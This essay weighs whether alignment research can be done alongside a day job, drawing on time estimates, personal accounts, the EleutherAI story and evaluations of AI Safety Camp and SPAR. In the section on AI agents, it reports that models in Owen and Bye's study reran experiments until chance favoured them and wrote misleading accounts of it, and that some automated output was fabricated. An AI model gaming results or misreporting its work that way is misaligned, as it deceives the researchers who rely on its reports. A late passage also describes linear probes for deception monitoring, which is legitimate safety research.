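# Can alignment research be done part-time alongside a day job?

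## How much alignment research fits into evenings and weekends?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes model testing, security and policy. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers train a model or take an existing one, change something, and measure the effect on its behavior or internal computations. Theorists instead use mathematics and argument to study questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal. Other people mainly write, explaining results to newcomers or criticizing published work. Many who would like to take part have a job in another field that they cannot or will not leave, so they need to know how much they can do in a few hours a week.

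Part-time research here means roughly 5 to 20 hours a week alongside a job that pays the bills. People often confuse it with independent research, which is done outside any employer, and with unpaid research. Someone who works alone full-time on a grant is independent and paid. Someone living on savings may be unpaid and still have 40 hours a week for research. An engineer whom a nonprofit pays for one day a week alongside another job is part-time but not independent. Advice for someone with whole days free may not work for someone with only two-hour evenings.

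"Meaningful" also needs pinning down. It could refer to:

- a result that other people use, such as a repair to a common tool, a replication, or an idea that somebody builds on;
- a useful share of a team's project, where a more experienced person has usually chosen the question;
- a step into a full-time role, where the work is proof of ability and may have little scientific value in itself.

Small usable results can come quickly. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, suggests that software engineers who want to spend about 20 hours reproduce one finding from a paper that comes with code and data, then add a small change. Reproducing a finding takes much longer without the code. BlueDot also mentions Anthony Duong, who spent a few weekends on fixes to TransformerLens, a software library for examining the insides of language models. Contributing to a team's project depends more on working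 steady hours each week, since teammates are waiting. Moving into a job requires work that strangers can read and judge. None of these requires an original research question, and learning to find good ones takes most of the time.

### From working weeks to evenings

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, has published a timetable for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model works by examining its internal computations. The September 2025 version allows at most one full-time month, which he counts as about 200 hours, for the basics (linear algebra, coding a small language model from scratch, and a handful of standard techniques). It assumes the learner already knows some Python and machine learning. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway mini-projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one to two weeks and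 decide after each one whether to continue.

The conversion below assumes an eight-hour day and a five-day week, except for the basics, where it uses Nanda's own 200 hours.

| Stage | Hours | Weeks at 5 hours a week | Weeks at 10 | Weeks at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics (up to 1 month) | 200 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| One mini-project (1 to 5 days) | 8 to 40 | 1.6 to 8 | 0.8 to 4 | 0.4 to 2 |
| All mini-projects (2 to 4 weeks) | 80 to 160 | 16 to 32 | 8 to 16 | 4 to 8 |
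| One sprint (1 to 2 weeks) | 40 to 80 | 8 to 16 | 4 to 8 | 2 to 4 |

Spending the whole month on the basics and then finishing a first sprint takes 320 to 440 hours. That is four or five months at 20 hours a week, most of a year at 10, and 64 to 88 weeks at 5. Nanda's default after the sprint is to drop the project and start another, unless it is going very well.

These figures probably understate how long the work takes in the evenings. Nanda's 200-hour month implies a week of about 46 hours, so by his estimate the later rows should be about 15 percent higher. The table also counts an hour after work as equal to an hour in the office. If someone spends 20 minutes of every two-hour session remembering where they left off, then at 10 hours a week the basics take 24 weeks instead of 20.

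This evidence is one experienced supervisor's opinion, given mostly with full-time learners in mind. It concerns a subfield he recommends partly because it suits people learning alone, as the teaching material is good, the computing is cheap and experiments finish fast. Theory looks slower. In a public discussion of how long to try before asking for a grant, one newcomer with savings to live on proposed eight weeks and was told that 12 to 16 would be more sensible. Full-time, that is 480 to 640 hours, which would take roughly a year at 10 hours a week.

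### Slow skills on a stretched calendar

Part-time researchers have to contend with slow feedback as well as limited hours. Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they did well. Writing, running and debugging an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours. Feedback takes days for understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck and writing up results, and weeks for choosing the next experiment or deciding when to abandon a direction. Coming up with good research questions has the slowest feedback, on the order of months, and he regards it as the core of research taste, the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth the time.

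He advises learning the fast skills first and taking shortcuts on the slow ones, by extending somebody else's paper or taking an idea from a mentor. This suits part-time work well. In a two-hour evening, a part-time researcher can run something, see it fail and fix it many times, at about the same rate per hour as anyone else.

Working part-time makes the slow skills take much longer to learn. Over 48 working weeks, a full-time researcher can finish 24 to 48 sprints, each ending with a decision to continue or quit that later turns out well or badly. Someone working 10 hours a week can finish 6 to 12, and someone working 5 hours can finish 3 to 6. A part-time researcher may therefore need several years to make as many mistakes as a full-time colleague makes in one. Nanda's rules for getting unstuck also take longer to apply. He suggests trying another approach after five hours without learning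 anything new, and seriously considering another project after two days. At 5 hours a week, it takes a whole week to reach the first limit and more than three weeks to reach the second.

Nanda warns that some lines of work are fads, popular for a year or so before their limits become clear. Someone who takes 88 weeks to reach the end of a first sprint could easily find that other researchers have already left the topic.

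Some partial remedies take few hours. One is to read a paper's introduction, write down a guess at the methods and results, and then compare it with the rest of the paper. Another is to predict a mentor's answers before a meeting. Both give quick practice in judgment without requiring a project. Nanda recommends both as exercises but has not measured their effects.

### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps unattended. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, whom the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, used to check whether an idea was promising by building a rough version himself or asking a student. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer after a few days of computing, with almost no effort of his own. This suits someone with a day job well, since they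 can pose a question on Sunday and read the result on Wednesday night.

OpenAI's agents now complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks, each about one evening's work, on their own, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They still fail three quarters of the harder programming tasks that involve inference (running a trained model). Some researchers also spend up to $23,000 a day on the agents, so results from inside a laboratory are a poor guide to what a hobbyist can afford to do.

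*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment separately from coding. On eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt was allowed 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a data-center chip, within a total of 120 hours. The comparison was the best human attempt on each task, drawn from 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human score using less computing by a factor of 2.3 (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, that factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A model attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Someone with a day job could start such a run on Sunday night, pay for it from their salary,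 and have the result by Friday night.

The factor of 2.3 is a saving in computing, though, and a part-timer is short of hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied each problem and a fast, reliable score, so they did not test the choice of question. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the older Opus 5.0 lost about half its efficiency, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Their transcripts also show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, a weakness that matters for checking. The strongest human experts first measured how much results vary between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that.

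Agents do worse when they get the whole project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the research questions of two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for each question, and members of the original teams reviewed the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized their work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. The human reviewers knew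 that a machine had written the papers, and two questions is a tiny sample, but a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

Owen and Bye (2026) reached a similar result with a different test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They gave each of two models 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after a correction for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and their write-ups were misleading about this. Newer models that already knew the human method came closer but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, so a part-time researcher would still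 need to set aside time for checking.

Agents can also outperform people on problems where a score measures success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, presents agents that did better than human researchers on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The comparison involved only two human researchers, who Anthropic says spent seven days on four existing methods. In related work on repairing one alignment failure at a time, Anthropic contrasts problems scored by a benchmark with problems judged by people, who can miss errors. A question with a clear measure of success seems a good choice for a part-timer, but the result may add little that would not have appeared anyway, because a laboratory can give the same question to its own agents with far more computing power.

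BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises letting agents write all the code in a 30-hour project and spending the time on choosing experiments and writing up. Nanda was more cautious in 2025. He thought coding agents were a poor way to learn, and suggested that if an agent had written most of the code, researchers should reimplement key experiments by hand before publishing them. To check the code, BlueDot proposes asking the model that wrote it for a summary, then questioning it until the user is confident. Given what Owen and Bye found, this seems to rely too much on the model for any result that matters.

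If coding and running experiments fill half of a 40-hour sprint and an agent removes nine tenths of that work, the sprint falls to 22 hours, or 27 if checking the agent's work takes another five. At 10 hours a week, a four-week sprint would then take between two and three weeks. The split is a guess, but the speedup of about 1.5 to 1.8 times is close to one safety researcher's estimate in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, which is 1.5 to 2 times from 6 to 12 months of better tools. The same researcher found that moving from toy models to real ones slowed everything down again, because training took longer and the results were harder to judge. The alignment team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact built its own system for automated research, but Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the system did not usefully speed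 up the team's researchers.

Models probably save less time on the 200 hours of basics. A model makes a good tutor, but people still have to learn the material themselves, and anyone who skips it will struggle to notice when an agent's result is wrong.

No study seems to have measured how much AI agents help part-time safety researchers, and first-hand accounts are scarce. One person spent about 10 hours a week for three months and ended up with a classifier that performed badly. They then turned to building automated research loops, which they saw as the only realistic way to contribute. Some of the output was pleasantly surprising, but some was fabricated. An iOS engineer changing careers used Claude Code to add a test of moral reasoning to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software, in under three weeks, and the maintainers accepted it. Another experimenter spent about two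 hours in one day on a project in which Claude Code designed a protocol, wrote the code, made 400 calls to a model and analyzed the answers. These accounts show projects becoming small enough to fit around a job, but only the engineer's gives any sign that someone else wanted the result.

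## What have people with day jobs achieved, and what stopped others?

In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022), the physicist Steven Byrnes gives one of the fullest accounts of moving from spare-time alignment work to a full-time job in the field. He recalls that in 2019 he had just finished with one hobby and picked the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people) as the next. He had a full-time job and two young children, and in his spare time he read and wrote posts and comments on LessWrong, a discussion site where a good deal of alignment research first appears.

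He was frustrated by how little time he had and started looking for a way to be paid for the research. The usual advice was to apply to a safety organization or return to graduate school, but he had high living expenses and did not want to leave Boston. He considered making his existing job more relevant to alignment, for instance by joining colleagues on a machine-learning project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but nothing came of it. He kept posting, pursued one odd idea until he lost interest and then another, and taught himself neuroscience along the way. Eventually he made enough progress to win a grant for full-time independent research. In 2022 he finished a fifteen-part introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI, and he was still posting about his neuroscience work in October 2025.

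Byrnes believes he did "dramatically better" this way than if he had started in an institution, though he can't know how that would have gone. He doesn't give his weekly hours, so we can't compare his route with working 5 or 10 hours a week. He had also spent 15 years becoming an expert in physics. He calls that expertise completely irrelevant to his life now, but he had presumably already had years of practice at choosing research problems and giving up on bad ones, which are skills that take a long time to learn.

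### The case for a well-aimed hobby

Byrnes grants that a job brings more hours, money for equipment and colleagues to share the work, but he thinks hobbyists can often choose better projects, which is why important work so often begins in somebody's free time. In his view, anyone who needs to be paid straight away must find a project that is both important and fundable today, and that usually means compromising on each. A hobbyist doesn't have to persuade a funder, so they can choose a project for its importance alone. Once they have found one, they can look for funding and get the advantages of a job too.

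Byrnes wrote the essay after meeting students who hoped to do safety research under a sympathetic doctoral supervisor. He thinks some of them should, but he wants them to understand the drawback. The project would have to advance AGI safety and also satisfy peer reviewers, the supervisor's future grant committees, the dissertation committee and whoever later reads the student's CV.

Much of Byrnes's evidence comes from his time as a graduate student, when he wanted to improve solar cells. In his first two labs he coauthored two papers on fashionable physics, since cited about 1,400 and 500 times, which he says had no chance of leading to a better cell. In his free time he tidied up optical simulation code and put it on GitHub, and people at at least two solar-cell companies have told him they use it. Because the same person did both the paid and unpaid work, differences in talent can't explain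 the contrast, but Byrnes is the only judge of what was useful.

The argument seems strongest for people with an unusual idea. Someone who thinks the big laboratories are already working on roughly the right problems gains little from choosing their own, and gives up the laboratories' resources by working alone. The argument is also weaker for anyone using the hobby to get hired, because they again have to please someone else, such as a hiring manager or a grantmaker. Byrnes's reading and writing cost almost nothing, but training models would cost more.

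*Doing Research Part-Time is Great* (2024) is by a finance worker in the UK who does biophysics with a university group. The writer used to assume that someone working a fifth of full-time hours would be a fifth as effective as a full-timer, but now guesses 30 to 90 percent as effective, citing freedom to try risky ideas and less pressure to publish. That would make each part-time hour worth 1.5 to 4.5 full-time hours, which is hard to believe without output to support it, and the writer calls their one solo publication "trash". They also emailed possible supervisors for about two years, roughly a new one every couple of weeks, before anyone took them on.

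When Byrnes worked on lidar, which uses lasers to measure distance, he cared about the project and sometimes felt that its survival depended on him. He thought about it at night and in the shower, and his work on AGI safety moved slowly. When he worked on military navigation algorithms, which had never excited him much, he thought about AGI safety instead. By his account, a move to more interesting work could slow part-time research even if the hours stayed the same.

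### When nobody notices that a project has failed

In the essay, Byrnes quotes a reader of the draft who objected that nobody tries very hard at a side project, so there is always an excuse when it fails. The reader knew several people who had put huge amounts of time into side projects that were going nowhere, and suspected that a serious full-time attempt would have made them give up and try something else.

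Byrnes replies, more or less, that people should not do that. Hobbyists have no obligations to anyone, so they can drop a project and start on something unrelated. AGI safety was the fifth hobby he had pursued intensely for years.

This shows that hobbyists are free to stop, but it doesn't help them notice that they should, which was the reader's worry. In *If I want to test how good I would be*, a 26-year-old machine-learning engineer set out a plan with this problem. The engineer wanted to find out "as fast as possible" whether they could become a safety researcher, while working full-time. They would read about value learning (how an AI system could learn what people want), ask questions, publish posts and see whether anyone engaged. Watching for engagement is a sensible test, but it needs a deadline. The engineer set none and meant to continue until their interest waned.

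### Three people who got less far

A software engineer at a start-up tried much the same thing as Byrnes and described the result in a comment on his essay. The engineer had begun the previous December, with regular advice from an alignment researcher. The modest goal was to pick a paper, do some further work on it and publish a short post on LessWrong. The engineer never published the post, because they had little time to work on it and little energy when they did. They reckoned that a year at that rate would have produced almost nothing. They had also picked a paper that was not really about AI safety.

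This engineer found their job dull, just as Byrnes found navigation algorithms dull, so a boring job is evidently not enough. They disliked programming and said they could do good mental work only on things that interested them, so the job left them drained by the evening. Byrnes recommends a pleasant, invigorating job with good work-life balance, which is harder to find than a dull one, especially if it must not be so absorbing that it takes over the evenings too. The engineer planned to quit and live on savings for a while. They still advised others to try research as a hobby first, but warned that failing at it in spare time does not mean someone would fail at it as a job. People who try research in the evenings can therefore go on for a long time without learning whether it suits them, or reach the wrong conclusion.

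Another software engineer had followed online discussions of AI risk since 1999, concluded by about 2005 that they were not cut out for alignment research, and returned to it in 2017 thinking they could say something useful on neglected questions. In 2020 they were still working on it, unpaid, and described it as "in some sense" a hobby. They were unsure what they had achieved, and thought their biggest impact might just be making the field larger and more active. An engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay in similar terms, possibly the same person, had done "a bunch of work on AI safety" alongside a full-time software job and left open whether it amounted to much. Neither comment sounds unhappy. Someone working this way gives up little, since they keep a salary and enjoy the subject, but these comments don't show whether alignment research gained anything.

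Richard Möhn had far more time than either. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he recounts four years of trying to become a researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He spent the first year as a research student, running experiments on interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work, wrote software and applied to organizations that did not hire him. Then Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Nine months at 40 hours a week is about 1,560 hours, or three years of 10-hour weeks. Two funds then turned down his applications for further funding, and he left the field in March 2020.

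Möhn admits to some dawdling but mostly blames other things. His formal education stopped at a bachelor's degree in computer science, and he studied the basics of machine learning three times because he kept forgetting them. He now thinks he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning them properly. Instead, he tried from the start to produce results and get hired, and a single job application could take him a week. He moved between unrelated projects, so he started from scratch each time and did not get to know the researchers in any one area. He also had no mentor. In a reply to a reader, he wished he'd had a patient one with time for a weekly video call, who would have told him to study for a year or two before attempting research.

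Möhn's regret about jumping around seems to conflict with Byrnes's advice to drop things freely. Both changed direction several times, but Byrnes followed his curiosity and picked up neuroscience that he went on using, while Möhn often chose work to suit a possible employer. For example, he implemented a planning algorithm in the hope that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, would hire him. Byrnes warns about this kind of compromise, and Möhn made it without getting the salary. Möhn later wondered whether he should have stayed with programming-language theory, which already interested him, rather than switching to machine learning because it looked more relevant.

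Möhn's job was only part-time during his attempt, so his case is limited evidence about full-time jobs in particular. It does show that more hours would not have made the attempt succeed. A mentor might have helped him, although the start-up engineer talked regularly with a researcher and still produced nothing.

### Work that other people used

A grant or a job shows that somebody thought a researcher was promising, but it is a better sign of achievement when other researchers use the work. One possible example is the "logit lens", a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

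A language model such as GPT-2 turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, changes that list layer by layer, and only at the end converts it into a score for every token that could come next. The version of GPT-2 that nostalgebraist studied has lists of 1,600 numbers, 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method was to do the final conversion early, after an intermediate layer. If h is the normalized list at that point, and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn tokens into lists, then softmax(hWᵀ) gives the probabilities the model would assign to each next token if it stopped there. The first layers often gave nonsense, or a word of the right grammatical type. The middle layers usually gave a fairly good guess, which the remaining layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the early guess would have completed the word as "autoreceptor",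 and the later layers corrected it to "autoregressive".

Nanda's 2025 guide for newcomers still lists the technique. Bau Lab, an interpretability group, introduces it in its teaching material as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model's internal workings. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to the post in July 2026. But the technique gives nothing readable before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and other researchers later trained a correction for each layer, called the tuned lens.

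The original needed one public model, a notebook of code and a blog post, so it is about the right size for a project alongside a job. But nostalgebraist does not say in the post how they earned a living, referring only to "my work with GPT-2", and their LessWrong profile mentions no employer. The post is therefore good evidence that researchers will adopt a useful idea from a blog, but it is not evidence about day jobs. A later post, *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), about the assistant character that language models play, drew comments from alignment researchers including Sam Marks and David Krueger.

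GPT-Neo came from EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In a first-year retrospective, EleutherAI (2021) calls itself a "little hobby project". The members who introduce themselves there include a web developer, a front-end engineer and a research scientist, but also a doctoral student and an undergraduate, so only some were fitting the work around a job.

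In about a year, these volunteers released an 800-gigabyte collection of training text called the Pile and three language models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. They also released the first version of the Evaluation Harness, software for testing language models, which EleutherAI now calls the standard tool for measuring open models. Some volunteers did ordinary work that didn't require them to come up with a research question. Laurence Golding, the web developer, found the group through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing data. Janko Prester, the front-end engineer, was welcome because the machine-learning engineers needed JavaScript and hated writing it.

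EleutherAI's circumstances were unusual. It was the height of the pandemic and the founders, in its words, "didn't exactly have anything better to do". One of them already had free access to many of Google's AI chips, and the cloud company CoreWeave later supplied more computing in return for thanks and a public release of the resulting model. Even so, Phang and colleagues report trouble keeping volunteers. People who had been enthusiastic gradually did less, delivered late or never delivered, and delayed everyone else.

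Most of what EleutherAI's members built was also infrastructure rather than alignment research. Their first direct contribution to alignment was a forum post about the implications of scaling. They argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study, but people with no interest in safety can use public models too, so the net benefit is debatable. Still, two of the three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, later started Conjecture, an alignment organization, and Leahy credits EleutherAI with giving him the skills to do it.

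EleutherAI's volunteers decided that spare time was not enough. When the group announced in early 2023 that it was becoming a nonprofit, its members had written 28 papers in 18 months. But it said the biggest obstacle to doing more was the strain of doing cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour job, which it called "unsustainable for most contributors". By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. The group had a reason to stress the need for paid staff, since the announcement also invited donations, but many of its core members had in fact left for jobs or companies elsewhere.

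EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and it has produced more than 200 papers. It asks people who mainly want to learn about research to watch rather than join in. Volunteers with no research experience still keep coming, and in August 2025 EleutherAI started a summer program designed for them.

### What the cases share, and who writes about them

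Free time is a poor explanation for who succeeded. Byrnes had very little, and Möhn had more than anyone. The people who succeeded mostly started with a skill they could use at once, such as physics, web development or running large models. They also worked in public, where researchers could read a half-finished idea and respond within days. This feedback probably made up in part for not having a mentor, and working in public let people notice them without a formal application. Möhn published too, but he was still learning the basics. These patterns come from a handful of stories, and other people with the same advantages may well have failed.

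Successful people have more reason to write about how they did it, so published accounts make success look much more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 people try alignment research in their evenings and 10 succeed. If half of the successful ones write about it, and 1 in 100 of the others do, a reader will find 5 stories of success and about 10 of failure, and might conclude that a third of people succeed when the true figure is 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. People do read accounts of failure, and Möhn's is his most popular article on LessWrong. But he tried for four years and had a lot to tell. Someone who gave up after three evenings is unlikely to write a post about it, and the post by the engineer who planned to test their fit doesn't report an outcome.

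Byrnes also supports his case with famous examples. The founders of the charity evaluator GiveWell began by researching charities with colleagues at their hedge fund, and David Denkenberger was a mechanical engineering professor when he became curious about how to feed people in a nuclear winter. Byrnes adds that nearly everyone who started something really new did so in their free time. Even if that is true, these examples include only people who succeeded, so they don't show how likely a free-time project is to succeed, which a person deciding how to spend their evenings needs to know.

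He notes that he and several of the people he admires turned their hobbies into jobs about as soon as they could. His story is good evidence that a hobby can lead to a research career, but it doesn't show much about what someone could achieve by staying part-time for ten years. The engineer who returned to alignment in 2017 is a closer example of that, and after three years could not say what the work had achieved.

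## What do part-time research programs produce?

Part-time research programs give people who would otherwise work alone in the evenings a research question, a few teammates and a date for a final presentation. Two of these programs publish enough about themselves to examine: AI Safety Camp (AISC), which began in 2018, and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR).

People who want to lead a project at AI Safety Camp propose one. The camp helps them improve their plans and publishes the ones it accepts, then each lead picks a team from the applicants. Leads of research projects need some earlier research experience, such as a year of doctoral study or a previous camp. The camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects for 2026, which ran for 14 weeks, from January 12 to April 19. The camp asked every team member for a weekly meeting and 10 hours a week, up from 5 in 2024. Over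 14 weeks, that comes to 140 hours, or three and a half full-time weeks. The organizers had no money for stipends when they recruited leads for 2026. Some teams do no alignment research, and the 2026 projects included a YouTube channel and a campaign of nonviolent resistance.

SPAR began as a program for students organized by groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, according to its *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* page. The nonprofit Kairos now runs it and also takes mid-career professionals. Mentors propose the projects, choose their own mentees and work 2 to 10 hours a week. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student. Mentees usually work 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over the 13 weeks of the spring 2026 round, which had more than 130 projects. For the latest round, Kairos received 6,000 applications, up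 from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

Applying takes time too. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records that one successful applicant, yeedrag, spent nine hours on applications and interviews for an unpaid place in SPAR's fall 2025 round. That is most of a week's research time for someone with a job. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects that fall got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten, though the second group may also have been keener or better qualified. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, so someone short of time might do better to apply to projects with less famous mentors.

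### How many participants became researchers?

In January 2024 Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, published the most detailed assessment of either program. They looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC's fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Of the 101, 21 people (20.8 percent) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterward, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9 percent of the 101) whose careers had plausibly turned toward AI safety because of the camp.

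They also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies. Four people called the camp pivotal, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four in 24 is 17 percent, but people with strong feelings are the most likely to answer a survey. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6 percent. Holton, the lead investigator, thought the 7.9 percent figure was the most reasonable and put the true rate at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. The 7.9 percent figure is based on only eight cases, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent.

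The cost per new researcher is the yearly budget divided by the number of people converted. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and took the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000:

| Yearly budget | 5 percent become researchers | 10 percent become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

Their headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out the lowest and highest estimates. At the survey's lower bound of 1.6 percent, the cost would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000. For comparison, they found that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, paid about $53,000 for a year of one person's training.

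These figures don't include the participants' own time. Under the 2026 requirement, 100 people would put in 14,000 hours in total, or 1,400 to 2,800 hours of mostly unpaid work for each new researcher. Most of those hours would come from people who don't become researchers.

AISC's organizers commissioned the assessment and commented on it before publication. Arb's two directors are former participants, and the report names one of them, Gavin Leech, as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Holton investigated independently, and an organizer later said they had asked for an honest evaluation. A commenter replied that people very rarely publish strongly negative findings about whoever is paying them.

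A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. People who apply to AISC already care about AI safety, and some of the eight might have switched careers anyway. A study could check this by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the gap between them and accepted applicants can be small, so its records might already support such a study. The method could also miss real effects, because someone who would have entered the field anyway might not count as a conversion, even if the camp got them there sooner. AISC quotes Ariel Gil, who guessed that without the camp they would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later.

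Arb Research also counted weak papers the same as important ones. It chose not to judge the quality of anyone's research because it thought nobody could easily tell how much a paper contributes to safety.

The assessment's biggest gap for someone with a day job is that it does not separate employees from students. It mentions Rai Pokorny, a software engineer at Google who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, but says the camp probably played a smaller part in his move. Erik Leklem, who was leaving a US government career in national security when he joined a 2026 team, wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that the camp was a big part of what pushed him. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate for employees. Employees may have less energy for the project than students, but they may also bring skills that an organization can use immediately.

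### What a hundred hours is good for

Around 2022, an independent alignment researcher interviewed some AISC participants and mentors to find out what the camp was for. The researcher estimated that a project took about a hundred hours. Before the interviews, the researcher had guessed that 25 percent of the camp's value came from the research itself. Afterward, the researcher lowered this to 15 percent, and attributed 35 percent to testing whether research suited the participant and 30 percent to having something to show other people. Participants admitted that they had not been very ambitious, because the camp was short and they wanted to finish something they could be proud of. They often valued what they had learned about themselves more than what they had learned about AI. The researcher also thought a short, fixed length favored engineering over conceptual work, because conceptual work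 involves many false starts.

The camp's coordinator agreed with these weights for the first five camps but thought they left out the connections people made, which had mattered a lot for some careers. He also argued that participants learn to contribute by seriously attempting rigorous research together. On that view, the research matters even when it produces little, because people can't test their fit for research by doing something easier. He expected research to account for 35 percent of the value of future in-person camps and testing fit to account for 15 percent.

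The question came up again in 2024, when AISC's organizers announced they were running the ninth camp without funding and could not afford a tenth. A critic noted that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. The critic also compared a post of their own with a camp team's post on soft optimization, which means limiting how hard an AI system pursues an imperfect goal. The critic's post had taken nine person-weeks. The critic estimated that the team's had taken 24 (four people working half-time for 12 weeks) and judged it slightly worse.

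A member of the team replied that 12 to 15 person-weeks was closer, since they had worked about 10 hours a week. Four people working 10 hours a week for 12 weeks comes to 480 hours, or 12 full-time weeks, so the correction looks right. The corrected figure is half the critic's, but the team was still slower. The team member pointed out that they had been beginners, had spent much of the time learning the topic, and had found it difficult to do part-time. We can't tell from one pair of posts, with an author judging their own work, how much of the difference came from inexperience and how much from the broken-up hours.

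One of the organizers, Linda, replied that AISC deliberately sets a lower bar than MATS, a full-time mentored program. It accepts people whom more selective programs miss or who can't take the time off, and it backs any project with a plausible case for reducing AI risk. She added that one participant had regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else. A researcher at Apollo Research, a safety organization, wrote that they might never have entered the field without AISC, and that about four of the six people on their team were alumni. That proportion is high, but it comes from looking back at people who succeeded.

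A grant evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund was happy with the grants to early camps but found the project leads for a later one much weaker, and recommended against funding it. If that judgment was fair, Arb's figure of 5 to 10 percent does not apply to the camp as it was by 2024. The camp has continued, with new editions in 2025 and 2026, and its organizers now plan to check the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously.

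### Two projects from the 2025 camp

A team at the 2025 camp took up soft optimization again, this time with experiments. The usual approach starts with a reference policy, which is a way of behaving known to be tolerable, and a proxy score that only roughly captures what people want. It then trains a new policy to maximize the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the reference.

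The alternative, quantilization, ranks the reference policy's possible actions by the proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so a very unlikely action stays unlikely even if it scores highly. Theorists liked the idea, but few people had tried it. AI Safety Camp reports that the team built practical versions and found that they beat the usual approach in both settings it tested, a classic multistep learning task and a task involving a language model. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the team had trouble finding suitable tests and used only these two.

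Four other participants studied linear probes for detecting deception. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. It computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights and a constant learned from labeled examples of honest and deceptive text. A high total means the text is probably deceptive. Monitoring with probes takes little extra compute because the model already produces the activations whenever it runs. The team found that probes did about as well as having a language model read and judge the text.

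The team submitted this to a workshop after about six weeks. At 10 hours a week each, that would be around 240 hours in total, or six full-time weeks. Apollo Research published a similar result at about the same time. The agreement makes the finding more believable, but it also means the field would have learned much the same thing without the camp. The team went on to test different probes and won computing time from an outside program for further work.

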